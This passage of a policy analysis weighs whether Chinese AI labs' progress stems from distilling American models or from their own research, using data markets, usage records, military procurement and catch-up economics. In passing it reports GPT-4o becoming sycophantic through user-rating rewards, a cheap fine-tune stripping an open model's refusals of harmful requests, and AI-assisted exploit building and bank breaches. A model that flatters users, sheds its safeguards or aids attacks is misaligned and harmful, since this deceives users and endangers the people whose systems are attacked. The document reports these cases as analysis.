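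The newsletter treats this account as anecdotal, and one of the examples is weak. The newsletter's sources said Moonshot had built Kimi K2.5 on DeepSeek-V3. But the newsletter also cites Nvidia's documentation, according to which Moonshot started from its own Kimi K2 base model and continued pre-training on about 15 trillion tokens, roughly as many as DeepSeek used for the whole of V3. Moonshot may have borrowed DeepSeek's design, but it did extensive training itself. Z.ai also built its own system for running RL faster.

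Anthropic's figures weakly support the warning. Of the three companies it accused in February 2026, DeepSeek has had the most influence on other developers' research, and it had by far the fewest exchanges with Claude. But three companies are too few to establish a pattern, and the causation could run the other way, since a laboratory with good ideas of its own has less need for answers from another company's model.

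## Data and deployment: who learns from use and who benefits from it

The later stages of training need data that isn't on the open web. American developers have a better supply of it, and more revenue to buy it with. Chinese models have still spread widely, because they are cheap and anyone can download them. So far this has helped users more than the companies that make the models.

### Four kinds of data

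| Kind of data | Who leads | Can a rival get it by questioning a model? |
|---|---|---|
| Public text | Neither side by much | It has no need to |
| Expert work bought from people | United States | Largely, since a model trained on experts' answers can write similar ones |
| Practice environments for RL | American vendors, some of which sell to China | Partly, since a model can write tasks and checks, but somebody has to make sure they work |
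| Records of how customers use a product | American companies, at least for business use | Hardly, since the answers don't show how customers reacted to them |

Developers everywhere can collect the same web pages, and they have already used nearly all the good human writing on the open internet, according to Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026). Some companies also have large private collections. In *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026), the Bank of Italy economist Taboga mentions Google's web index and YouTube but thinks Alibaba and Tencent have comparable assets.

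Spending differs most on expert work. By September 2025, the leading AI laboratories were each paying roughly $1 billion a year for data annotation (Hovde, 2025, *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector*). Mercor alone took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from companies that build foundation models (茄子, 2026, *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年*). Huxiu puts China's total budget for high-end training data at one to two billion yuan, or about $150 million to $300 million. That figure probably excludes purchases abroad, since Forbes estimates that Chinese laboratories spend $500 million a year with American data companies.

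A practice environment is a simulated workplace for RL, with software for the model to use, tasks to attempt and a program that checks whether each attempt succeeded. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that a faithful copy of a Slack-style messaging system costs about $300,000. To make one set of test environments, Mercor had 256 professionals spend five to ten days each building imaginary firms with internal files. Four American vendors have more than 75% of the market for practice environments by one industry count, and they charge four or five times as much for exclusive access to an environment.

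Chinese developers can buy some of these environments. Dagher quotes the research firm SemiAnalysis as saying that access to environments from the American vendor Surge "played a huge part" in improving Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking and Z.ai's GLM-4.6. If SemiAnalysis is right, some of the progress that American officials attribute to distillation came from lawful purchases from American companies, which are neither extraction nor native research.

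Data vendors disagree about selling to Chinese laboratories. Scale has a policy against it and says it has turned down revenue as a result, according to Fenkell (2026) in *Training Data Is a National Security Asset*. Mercor plans to open an Asian office next year and wants Chinese model developers among its clients there, Osawa reports in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*.

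Usage records include what customers asked, which answers they accepted and what they corrected. Huxiu reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan for a single record of a real user's behaviour and about 10,000 yuan for a complete work process. Chinese developers have also bought other people's conversations with Claude from resellers. Taboga's argument that nobody can buy usage data or easily reproduce it is therefore too strong. But a reseller has only the traffic that passes through its own service, while Anthropic has the records of all its customers, subject to their privacy settings and contracts.

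### Whether China could replace American models with experts

Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI start-up Zyphra, argues that American laboratories also distil, but from people. They pay experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning, and Chinese laboratories then learn from the resulting models and from one another. On this view, Chinese developers use American models because this is cheaper and easier than managing thousands of specialists, but China has plenty of experts and could quickly build its own data industry if it had to.

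A rough calculation supports Millidge on price. Alibaba's Siriser and ByteDance's Xpert pay professionals 100 to 500 yuan for a task that can take hours, according to Novaknown's *China’s Professionals Are Moonlighting for Their Replacements* (2026). Paying for a million such tasks would cost $15 million to $74 million. Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors, and with the same markup the total would be $22 million to $110 million. A million answers of 10,000 tokens each from Claude Opus 4.8, at $25 per million output tokens, would cost $250,000. Each expert example would therefore cost about 90 to 440 times as much, although an expert's work may well be worth more than a model's answer.

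Moonshot could afford even the higher bill. It had annual recurring revenue of around $300 million in June 2026, and a Huxiu article from November puts its valuation at as much as $50 billion.

Quality and time are bigger obstacles. Epoch AI interviewed 18 people in the industry and concluded that finding experts isn't especially hard, but managing them and checking their work is. According to Dagher, Nathan Lambert visited most of the leading Chinese laboratories in the spring and found "almost no data industry" comparable to the American one. Dagher wants Washington to ban data sales to China, so he has a reason to stress how hard the data is to replace. But Huxiu describes similar problems from inside the Chinese market. In its account, a 5-million-yuan order passes through so many subcontractors that the price falls to 1.5 to 3 yuan per item, and only the first 5% of the data is careful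 work, with padding for the rest.

Chinese buyers have started training models with and without a supplier's data to see whether it helps, and they permanently drop suppliers whose data doesn't. Data companies are also attracting money, and some less than a year old are worth $2 billion or more. In June, China's National Data Administration called for experts to do more annotation, including for reinforcement learning.

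Millidge's account of RL also makes the switch look harder. He thinks the usual difficulties are building varied environments that the model can't cheat and checking its attempts accurately, and that a shortage of starting examples rarely holds RL back. He expects laboratories to develop the environments and checks themselves, but American vendors have spent years learning to make them. China could probably replace Claude's worked answers fairly soon, though matching the American supply of environments would take longer, and nobody has published a good estimate of how long.

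### Whether users make the next model better

A good model attracts users, who bring in revenue and leave records of their work. The developer can spend the revenue on chips, researchers and expert data for the next model, and may train it on the records. If the next model is better as a result, it attracts more users, and the cycle repeats.

The revenue part of this loop clearly works, and it favours the American companies. The six leading Chinese developers earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Mercor, which only supplies training data, earned about twice as much in six months as Moonshot was on course to earn in a year.

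It is harder to tell how much the records help. Laboratories presumably find them useful, since they pay well for them and some test purchased data before buying more. Huxiu reports that the founder of one Chinese application company asked a friend at DeepSeek for advice on technical trends, and the friend suggested giving up the product and selling the data. The company was already profitable, but the founder found DeepSeek's prices for data tempting.

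Cursor offered more direct evidence in September 2025, when it reported on a code-completion model that it had trained on users' reactions to its suggestions. The new model's suggestions had a 28% higher acceptance rate, though it made 21% fewer of them. Code completion is a narrow task with immediate feedback, and training a model to withhold suggestions that users would probably reject doesn't make it better at hard problems.

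Feedback can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the rewards it used to train GPT-4o. The updated model flattered people so much that OpenAI withdrew it within days, and the company later said the ratings had probably contributed.

Judging by the rankings, the number of users doesn't seem to matter most either. Taboga says OpenAI has the most consumer subscribers, yet Anthropic's model led Artificial Analysis's index in early December. Anthropic's records of business use may be more valuable than a larger number of casual conversations. DeepSeek and Moonshot also came within months of the frontier with far fewer paying customers. Usage data probably helps a company improve its product and may help it choose what to train next, but the case that it determines who leads at the frontier is weak.

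### Downloads that bring in little money

Chinese developers reach many of their users through open weights, which return little usage data to them. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on China published a report on why American companies use Chinese models. Companies told the committees that the models are cheap, easy to customise and close to the leading ones in performance. Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads from the main open-model repository over the preceding year, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). This figure is a poor measure of actual use, because a download can mean anything from a quick test to a large product.

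In one of the committees' examples, Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls a day. Airbnb hasn't paid a Chinese developer for any of this, and if the conversations stay on those servers, Alibaba gets no usage data either. In another example, DoorDash has spent at least $5,000 on computing for each of 25 families of Chinese models it has deployed.

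The chairmen compare this with Huawei's network equipment, which Congress later set aside $5 billion to remove. The comparison is only partly convincing, because DoorDash said it could move most uses to other models almost immediately, although one model built into a larger system could take up to six months to replace. Tracing the models may be harder than replacing them, because anyone can alter and rename a downloaded model. The committees chose the three companies as illustrations, so their use doesn't show how common the practice is across the economy.

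OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many companies' models, shows how quickly customers can switch models. Closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI handled 62% of its tokens in one week of January 2026 and 23% in a week of July. These models' volume still almost tripled, from 4.6 trillion to 13.2 trillion tokens a week, because OpenRouter's total grew nearly eightfold.

A share of tokens isn't a share of revenue. Taboga cites average prices from 2025 of $1.86 per million tokens for closed models and $0.23 for open ones. If those prices still held in July, and all the remaining tokens went to open models, the four American companies would have received

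0.23 × 1.86 / (0.23 × 1.86 + 0.77 × 0.23) ≈ 71%

of the spending with 23% of the traffic. (The 0.23 appears twice by coincidence, once as a share and once as a price.) Part of the rest would go to the companies that run the open models, which aren't always the ones that made them.

The strongest Chinese models are no longer especially cheap. Running Artificial Analysis's full test suite cost $2,437 with Kimi K3, compared with $3,443 for GPT-5.6 Sol and $712 for the weaker GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 also generated text at less than half the speed of Claude Fable 5. Within days of releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot had more customers than it could serve and paused new subscriptions. The chip shortage therefore limits revenue as well as research.

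Chinese developers have begun asking for a larger share of the money made from their models. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

### When a delay of several months matters

For most ordinary uses, a model a few months behind the frontier is nearly as valuable as the leading one. A customer-service assistant that works well remains useful after Anthropic releases a better model. The number of organisations using such models matters more than a few months' lead.

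Suppose that 20% of one country's factories adopt a new ability immediately and the rest never do. In a second country, the ability arrives seven months later and 60% adopt it at once. (The shares are invented.) Over 60 months, the first country gets 60 × 0.2 = 12 units of benefit and the second gets 53 × 0.6 = 31.8, about 2.7 times as much. Closing the seven-month lag would add only 4.2 units to the second country's total.

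China's industrial policy fits this reasoning. January's AI+Manufacturing policy package supports fine-tuning and distillation so that factories can run small, cheap models. Local governments also hand out vouchers for computing, data and model services. These programmes show what Beijing wants, but they aren't evidence of how much factories have gained. A small model that inspects parts or schedules repairs can also be distilled from a Chinese teacher model, so the benefits don't depend on continued access to Claude or GPT.

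Much of the gain from cheap models that are nearly as good as the best goes to users, and the companies that sell such models can easily lose out to one another. Around the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, Zhipu's shares fell 35.1% and MiniMax's fell 17.1%, while Alibaba, which has many other businesses, lost only 0.7%. Taboga warns that other news affected the markets at the same time, but the pattern suggests that investors saw Moonshot's success mainly as a threat to its closest Chinese competitors.

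Other uses reward whoever has the capability first. A software flaw that nobody else knows about is valuable to an attacker, but loses much of that value once the software's maker fixes it. If the leader's model finds a hundred serious flaws and the makers fix ninety of them before a rival has a similar model, the rival can find only the remaining ten and whatever the leader missed. A lead in AI research may also matter more than one would expect from its length in months if the best models speed up work on their successors.

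In September an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete exploits (working attacks on software flaws) about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier as too dangerous. The House chairmen conclude that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Five months isn't much less than six, though, and it is more worrying that anyone can download the Chinese model. Bot Mutiny reports that an estimated $4,400 was enough to cut the model's refusals of harmful requests from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6%.

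An attacker doesn't always need to be the first to find a flaw, because many organisations are slow to install fixes. The chairmen cite public reports that an attacker breached several South Korean banks and other financial institutions in September and October with a Chinese-made, open-source tool that ran at least partly on a DeepSeek model. The leader has the best chance of finding unknown flaws in well-defended systems, but a follower can still do a lot of damage to systems with weaker defences.

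### Military and state use

American models' answers could reach Chinese state systems in two ways. A military laboratory can train its own small model on them, or a government body can deploy a commercial Chinese model whose developer trained it on them. The public evidence for the first route is mostly research, while the evidence for the second includes purchases.

Reuters found that researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had used American models' outputs to train small, specialised models that can run locally, according to The Citizen's *Chinese military researchers use US AI models to develop defence systems*. Reuters reviewed more than 80 papers and patents, according to TechRadar's *Chinese military reportedly uses American AI models to train its defense systems*. A paper shows that a team tried something, and a patent application may describe a system that nobody has built.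 In one paper that Cheung discusses, researchers at the North University of China distilled Claude into a text classifier and proposed using it to monitor social media, but Cheung doesn't report that any agency adopted it.

Procurement records are stronger evidence, because they show what the military is willing to pay for. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* describes dozens of documents, posted on a PLA purchasing platform over six months of 2025, in which buyers asked for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Defence companies had also won contracts to develop AI tools for the armed forces. BusinessWorld reported that Reuters saw a dozen PLA tenders that year that mentioned DeepSeek and one that mentioned Qwen, but couldn't verify all of the foundation's examples. A tender still doesn't show that the finished tool worked or that soldiers used it.

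Recorded Future (2025), a threat-intelligence company, judged it very likely that the PLA and Chinese defence companies had built intelligence tools on both Chinese and foreign models, including models from Meta and OpenAI. Using a foreign model inside a tool is different from distilling it.

The evidence also varies between Chinese companies. SCSP finds documented state use of DeepSeek and Qwen but only indirect ties for MiniMax and Moonshot, even though Anthropic alleged far more exchanges with Claude by those two than by DeepSeek. In public security, most of the distillation research Cheung found used Chinese teacher models. For example, engineers at a state-owned electronics company compressed a security model to run inside street cameras and pick out faces in poor light.

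None of these sources traces particular answers from American models through a Chinese model and into a working military system. SCSP's diagram shows how this could happen, but SCSP notes that the route hasn't been traced for every model. GPT or Claude may have contributed to the usefulness of DeepSeek's models, but the PLA's interest in those models doesn't show how much.

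## The argument that extraction explains China's progress, premise by premise

Nearly everyone in the dispute accepts that distillation helped Chinese developers, but they disagree about how much. The evidence that distillation explains most of the progress is fairly weak, and the case for Chinese research as the main cause has some of the same weaknesses.

### Who holds which view

The US government makes the strongest claims. CyberScoop reported that the three agencies put distillation at "the core" of the companies' strategy. The official quoted in AsiaOne's Reuters article said Washington considers distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. These are separate claims, because a company can build its strategy around distillation and still get most of its results from something else.

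The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, makes the fullest public case for this argument in *Adversarial Distillation* (2026). It considers the evidence strong enough to treat distillation as "a significant strategic threat", but distillation could be such a threat even if it accounted for only a tenth of China's progress. Just Security argues that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone", and most sceptics would agree.

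Among the sceptics, Toner told the Senate that several other factors are "at least as important". Nathan Lambert wrote in Interconnects in February that he wouldn't call distillation "a crucial factor" in the later stages of Chinese labs' training. In July he concluded in *Kimi K3*, also in Interconnects, that it had contributed to that model "at most to a relatively small degree". Beren Millidge thinks people have oversold distillation's effect. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz takes a middle position in *On Kimi K3*, calling distillation clearly part of the story but "nothing close to the whole story".

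Some people on the American side share these doubts. Mowshowitz quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser now at OpenAI, who didn't think distillation could explain away Kimi K3's performance. In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, Wildeford and Bearman call for sanctions on the companies but call the amount of ability that distillation transfers "unclear and disputed".

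### The case for extraction

The argument that extraction is the main cause needs four premises:

1. Chinese developers took American models' outputs at scale.
2. Those outputs carried the abilities in which Chinese models gained.
3. No substitute was as cheap.
4. The gains followed the taking.

The evidence for large-scale collection is strong, though CNAS slightly overstates it. Lambert estimates that three companies collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, and CNAS says that even a third of that would be larger "by orders of magnitude" than the 6.4 billion tokens DeepSeek used to fine-tune R1. A third would be 50 to 133 billion tokens, or 8 to 21 times as much, which is about one order of magnitude. On Lambert's assumptions, DeepSeek collected only 1.5 to 3.8 billion tokens from Claude, less than it used to fine-tune R1.

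One objection is that the number of answers doesn't show how useful they were. CNAS replies that these are capable companies facing fierce competition, and that distilling without benefit would be "a remarkable strategic error". It also quotes Wang Xiang, a researcher at Fudan University, who said that Chinese companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts".

This reply shows that the answers were worth something, but not that they were worth a lot. Mowshowitz points out that Moonshot would distil Claude even if it helped only a little. At Lambert's assumed length per exchange and Claude Opus 4.8's output price, Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges would have cost $0.9 million to $2.1 million, less than 1% of its annual revenue, so even a modest benefit would have justified the expense. The companies also risked American sanctions, but Wildeford and Bearman argue that they went ahead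 because they expected hardly any consequences.

The match between what the companies took and what their models do well is also ambiguous evidence. Coding features heavily in both, but customers pay for it, so a company that did no distillation would have worked on it too. CNAS notes that Chinese models do relatively well on programming tests such as SWE-Bench Verified and worse on abstract puzzles such as ARC-AGI, but acknowledges that outsiders can't tell whether distillation or the companies' priorities caused the pattern.

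A more promising approach is to look for abilities that an American model would refuse to demonstrate. Kimi K3 matched the best American models in some coding tests but was far behind in cyberattacks, which is odd because the two skills overlap. Mowshowitz discusses the hypothesis that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 largely on answers from Claude Fable 5, which refuses cyber tasks and so gave Moonshot no cyber answers to copy. But a developer could also get this result by leaving cyber material out of its own training data, as one user believed Z.ai had done with GLM-5.2.

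Later results don't fit the hypothesis well. Kimi K3.1 Pro matched Claude Mythos 5 on the AISI's new cyber ranges only three months later, after much more RL on the same base. *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) cites the cyber abilities of Z.ai's GLM 5.1 as evidence against the White House's claim that distilled models "do not replicate the full performance of the original". Kimi K3 may have picked up other traits from Claude, since it scored almost as high as Claude on a test of sycophancy. But sycophancy is closer to the copied style of the 2023 experiments than to a valuable skill.

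Extraction was probably the cheapest option. Lambert notes that getting an account for a banned API is far easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips, so for a laboratory with more money than chips, buying answers is one of the few ways to get more computing done. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* reports that a researcher at a Chinese laboratory called local data vendors a waste of time and limited resources.

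However, the price explains why companies chose distillation but doesn't show how they would have done without it. Moonshot could have afforded expert data, and Chinese open-weight models are often good enough to use as teachers. The best reply to this objection is that substitutes also take time. If finding experts and checking their work had delayed each model by three months, the lag would have grown by roughly that much, even for a company that could easily afford it.

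### The case for native research

The rival argument also depends on three premises: that Chinese developers found methods that work, that these methods gave them an advantage their American competitors didn't share, and that the gains didn't depend on answers from American models.

There is little doubt about the methods. Developers publish tests of models with and without a new method, which gives native research a kind of evidence that distillation lacks. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that a model with Attention Residuals, a Moonshot design that changes how information passes between layers, matched a standard model with 20% less training compute, making training 1.25 times as efficient.

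The evidence of an advantage over American companies is much weaker. Moonshot says its changes together made Kimi K3 about 2.5 times as efficient to scale up as Kimi K2, released a year earlier. AI methods in general improve about threefold a year, so this gain roughly keeps pace with the frontier and wouldn't narrow the gap, though Lambert takes it as a sign of how quickly such gains add up. Moonshot's figure also includes "refined training and data recipes." If those recipes used Claude's answers, part of the gain came from extraction rather than Moonshot's own research.

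Supporters can reply that Chinese developers did this well with far less money. Lambert says they have raised orders of magnitude less capital than their American rivals, and several rich American companies had weaker models than Moonshot's in July. This is impressive, but research may not be the main reason. Lambert mentions that Chinese companies had fewer users to serve, which left more of their compute for training, and that catching up costs less than taking the first big step.

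The strongest evidence that the gains didn't depend on American answers is R1-Zero, which learned to reason through RL without worked examples. Millidge argues that RL on a model's own attempts produces the largest improvements, while copied answers mostly help the model get started. But American models can supply those initial answers, as well as tasks and grades for RL, so a gain from RL may still have depended on them.

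Both arguments could also be wrong. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) lists several American contributions besides distillation, including smuggled chips, purchased RL environments and researchers returning from the United States. Evidence against distillation as the main cause therefore doesn't show that Chinese research explains the progress.

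### The gap over time

If extraction were the main cause of China's progress, the gap should have narrowed most when Chinese developers were extracting the most. The table compares the approximate Epoch Capabilities Index gaps that SCSP gives with the reported extraction.

| Period | Gap in ECI points | Reported collection of American answers |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 to January 2025 | 26 to 3 | Agencies date the campaigns from late 2024 |
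| January to November 2025 | 3 to 9 | DeepSeek and Moonshot, according to the agencies |
| November 2025 to July 2026 | 9 to 5 | The largest reported campaigns |

The first period is a serious problem for the extraction argument. The gap shrank by 23 points in 16 months, and the campaigns the agencies describe could have affected only the end of that period. The gap then tripled while DeepSeek and Moonshot were allegedly distilling American models. It narrowed during large reported campaigns only in the last period, and by much less than in the first.

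There are two good replies. First, the agencies said "at least late 2024", so the collecting may have started earlier, and Chinese researchers were already experimenting with GPT models' answers by then. Second, the gap in January 2025 was unusually small. Lambert attributes R1 to DeepSeek's speed in following OpenAI into reasoning models, and Mowshowitz adds that DeepSeek released R1 just before a series of new American models. Excluding that low point, the gap shrank from 26 points to 9 and then to 5. But most of the narrowing came before the largest campaigns.

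scaling01 tried to date large-scale distillation by looking for a sudden acceleration in Chinese progress. On Artificial Analysis's main index, Chinese laboratories have improved faster than American ones since some time between August and October 2025. scaling01 doesn't consider this a particularly good estimate and offers other explanations, including training aimed at the skills the index tests and the choice of the two fastest-growing Chinese laboratories. The ECI doesn't show the same clear advantage. On scaling01's trend lines, Moonshot gains 13.8 points a year and Z.ai 16.2, compared with 14.3 for OpenAI and 25 for Anthropic.

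Kimi K3's preliminary ECI score was exactly on the trend line for Chinese models, according to Mowshowitz. If the Claude Fable 5 data that Moonshot allegedly used had helped enormously, the score should have been well above that line. Mowshowitz thinks many of the model's gains come from its size, which is almost twice that of DeepSeek-V4. However, earlier Chinese models may also have learned from American ones, in which case the trend already includes the effect of distillation.

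The long-run average lag that Epoch AI found likewise does not rule out a large effect from distillation. If American companies were increasing their lead in compute, distillation could have helped Chinese developers a great deal just by keeping the lag from growing.

### Whether the companies that took more did better

Sokhansanj points out that DeepSeek had far fewer reported exchanges with Claude than Moonshot or MiniMax, yet is among China's strongest developers. The table extends this comparison by ranking companies by the number of exchanges Anthropic had reported by June 2026 and by their place in Lambert's July list of the eight developers with the strongest models.

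| Company | Rank by reported exchanges | Place in Lambert's list |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 1 | 8th |
| MiniMax | 2 | Not listed |
| Moonshot | 3 | 3rd |
| DeepSeek | 4 | Not listed |
| Z.ai | None reported by then | 5th |

Reported volume doesn't predict strength here. Z.ai ranked above Alibaba, and Moonshot ranked above both with about an eighth of Alibaba's exchanges. DeepSeek is a weaker example for Sokhansanj than it would have been in 2025, because it isn't on the list. But only four companies have reported exchanges, which is very little data. They would rank in exactly the order that distillation predicts one time in 24 by chance.

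Several other factors could hide a real effect:

- **Need.** Interconnected's author argues that independent laboratories distil because they lack the data that big technology companies get from their other businesses. If weaker companies distil more, a comparison will understate the benefit, just as the patients who take the most medicine are often the sickest. This division isn't as neat as the author thought, since Anthropic's largest reported campaign involved operators affiliated with Alibaba.
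- **Detection.** Amazon's cloud service also sells access to Claude, and CNAS notes that Anthropic may see little or nothing of those requests. Claude is also only part of the picture, since the agencies accuse Moonshot of distilling 18 American models, according to CyberScoop.
- **Timing.** The Alibaba campaign ended in early June, perhaps too late to affect the Qwen model in Lambert's list. MiniMax had the top Chinese model in a ranking of 8 December, so the order has already changed.
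- **Spillovers.** CNAS points out that once one Chinese company has absorbed an American model's abilities, others can distil its model. DeepSeek could therefore benefit from Claude without sending it any requests.

A better test would compare each company's models before and after a campaign with those of a company that wasn't collecting answers at the time, but such a company would be hard to find. The agencies' list doesn't include ByteDance, for example, but CNAS cites an interview in which a former ByteDance engineer appeared to confirm that distillation is widespread.

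### How large distillation's share could be

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wrote in May 2026 that he knew of no good estimate of how much distillation contributes. mtslive's *America First*, written that summer, mentions a rough estimate for Kimi K3 by the researcher Gavin Leech but calls the argument built on it speculation. The closest thing to a general estimate is still the several-fold saving in compute that Epoch AI suggested.

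The effective-compute formula shows roughly what such a figure would mean. Suppose a follower has a tenth of the leader's compute and frontier effective compute grows 10.5-fold a year. To be seven months behind, the follower must get about 2.5 times as much from each unit of compute as the leader does. If distillation multiplies the follower's efficiency by *d*, everything else must multiply it by 2.5/*d*. Because the factors multiply, distillation's share of the advantage is ln(*d*)/ln(2.5), and it shortens the lag by 12 × ln(*d*)/ln(10.5) months.

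| Gain from distillation (*d*) | Gain from everything else | Distillation's share | Reduction in lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2.1 | 20% | 0.9 months |
| 1.5 | 1.7 | 44% | 2.1 months |
| 2 | 1.25 | 76% | 3.5 months |
| 2.5 | 1 | 100% | 4.7 months |

Distillation would account for more than half of the advantage if *d* were above about 1.6. Epoch's several-fold saving would be well above that, which makes it the best quantitative support for the extraction view. But Epoch estimated, largely from small models, what distillation could achieve, not what Chinese companies got from it. The threshold also rises to 2.3 if the follower has only a twentieth of the leader's compute. The calculation also divides up the advantage at one moment, while the official's claim is about why the gap narrowed over several years.

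### An experiment that would settle it

The direct way to measure distillation's contribution is to train the same model twice, with and without the collected answers. Both versions would need the same base model, other data and total compute, so the version without the answers could use the leftover compute for more RL. Researchers would repeat the training several times to account for random variation, then score the models on private tests. If Moonshot's model scored 5 ECI points lower without the answers, for example, the answers contributed a little over four months of progress at the company's recent pace.

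A third version could replace the American answers with the best substitute, such as answers from a Chinese open-weight model or work by experts. Comparing it with the version that uses American answers would show how much the American models themselves mattered.

Testing whether distillation mattered more than native research also requires versions without the company's own new methods. Suppose the four versions got these invented ECI scores:

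| | Without American answers | With American answers |
|---|---|---|
| Without the new methods | 150 | 152 |
| With the new methods | 153 | 158 |

The answers add 2 points on their own, the methods add 3, and both together add 8. The other 3 points come from the combination, so they can't be credited to either one alone. Removing the answers from the full model would reduce the gain by 5 points, and removing the methods would reduce it by 6. These reductions add up to 11 points, more than the total gain. With results like these, even a perfect experiment wouldn't identify one main cause.

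Outsiders can't run the full experiment. According to CNAS, they lack the Chinese developer's base model and private data, and the collected answers are scattered across several American providers. The training would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and Epoch AI projects that training runs will cost over $1 billion by 2027. The results might also become outdated quickly. Using an American model as a grader may help much more or much less on problems that take 10 million tokens to solve than on problems that take 10,000.

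A smaller version that repeats only the later stages of training looks feasible. Moonshot has published the weights of some of its models, and Anthropic presumably has records of many of the exchanges it counted. Sokhansanj suggests that CAISI study how much distillation contributes to dangerous abilities, and CAISI could use both the weights and the records to do so. The main difficulty would be finding a base model whose training data didn't already include American models' answers.

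## Whether a follower that copies can overtake

Copying can bring a follower close to a leader but can't by itself put it ahead. Economists reached this conclusion long before language models existed, by studying how poorer countries catch up with richer ones. Still, some followers that started as imitators have overtaken the leader.

### Latecomers in economic theory

In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective*, the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron (1962) argued that starting late can be an advantage. In his account, latecomers don't simply retrace the leader's path. They can begin with machines that others have already invented and tested, and they often grow faster as a result. Fishlow (2003), in *Alexander Gerschenkron*, summarises the theory as claiming that more backward economies rely more on borrowed technology and need more help from institutions such as Germany's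 large banks or the Russian state. Fishlow adds that the theory explains little about the many countries that failed to develop.

Abramovitz (1986), in *Catching Up, Forging Ahead, and Falling Behind*, tested the idea on 16 countries and found that the lower a country's productivity was in 1870, the faster it grew over the next century or so. The rank correlation was −0.97, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. However, all 16 countries had industrialised by the end, so the sample leaves out followers that stayed behind. Abramovitz expected catching up to slow as the follower ran out of things to borrow. He also thought it required "social capability", meaning the education, companies and financial institutions needed to use the borrowed technology. These can improve as a country catches up, so he allowed that a follower might eventually overtake the leader.

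Nelson and Phelps (1966) presented two simple models of catching up in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*. In the first, people use the best methods from *w* years ago, where *w* is the backward-looking lag and is shorter if they are better educated. If *w* stays constant, the follower improves as fast as the frontier but never reaches it.

People in Beijing's AI industry described one such delay to AI Proem. They said an American laboratory might pay about $10 million for a set of expert data and get one or two months of exclusive use. Chinese laboratories then buy part of the same data for $1 million to $2 million and train on it. The story is secondhand, but if it is right, some of the lag is just the time it takes for the exclusivity to expire and the training to finish.

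In Nelson and Phelps's second model, the follower closes a fixed share of the gap each year. If the frontier advances 3% a year and the follower closes a tenth of the gap, the frontier eventually stays 30% ahead (0.03/0.1). The gap disappears only if the frontier stops advancing.

Rising costs help explain why catching up slows. *Technological Diffusion, Convergence, and Growth* (Barro and Sala-i-Martin, 1995) argues that copying is cheaper than inventing only over some range, and that copying tends to get more expensive as the follower gets closer to the leader. It also finds that weak property rights give leaders too little reason to invent and followers too much reason to copy. American AI companies make a similar argument about distillation.

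### A simple model of the gap

These ideas fit into one equation. Let *D* be the gap between leader and follower in points on some index of ability. The leader gains *g* points a year. The follower gains *n* points from its own research, and absorbs the gap at a rate *a* by learning from the leader in any way, including published papers and hiring as well as distillation. The gap then changes each year by

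*g* − *n* − *aD*

Benhabib and Spiegel (2002), in *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion*, derive an equation of this form as a special case of a model that adds the follower's own research to Nelson and Phelps's. The gap stops changing when the expression is zero, which happens at

*D* = (*g* − *n*)/*a*

Suppose the leader gains 15 points a year, the follower's own research adds 7, and *a* is 1. The gap settles at 8 points. If it starts at 26, it falls to 14.6 after one year, 10.4 after two and 8.9 after three, so most of the narrowing comes early. Halving *a* doubles the final gap to 16 points. The table shows other combinations, with the leader still gaining 15 points a year.

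| Follower's own research (*n*) | Absorption rate (*a*) | Gap settles at | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 15 points | 12 months |
| 7 | 0.5 | 16 points | 12.8 months |
| 7 | 1 | 8 points | 6.4 months |
| 7 | 2 | 4 points | 3.2 months |
| 12 | 1 | 3 points | 2.4 months |
| 15 | 1 | 0 | none |

The numbers are only illustrative. A *g* of 15 is close to OpenAI's recent pace on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but Anthropic's pace has been 25, which would make the gap 18 points instead of 8. Nobody has measured *n* or *a* for any Chinese company.

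Raising the copying rate, *a*, shrinks the gap but never makes it negative. To overtake, the follower needs its progress from its own research, *n*, to exceed the leader's progress, *g*. If *n* is 18, a follower that starts 8 points behind passes the leader after about 16 months. The old leader can then start copying, and if it copies at the same rate, the new leader ends up only 3 points ahead.

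The equation also shows why a steady lag is weak evidence about its causes. A follower with no research of its own would also settle 8 points behind if its *a* were 1.875. Both followers would then gain 15 points a year, the same as the leader, and outsiders could tell them apart only if the copying stopped. A shortage of chips, which the earlier compute formula converted directly into a lag, would mainly lower *n* here.

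China probably has enough educated people to absorb foreign technology. Benhabib and Spiegel found that countries below a minimum level of education absorb so little of it that they fall further behind. They identified 27 countries as likely to lose ground to the United States after 1960, and 22 of them did. China is well above any such minimum, since it can train its own near-frontier models.

### Soviet computers and Korean memory chips

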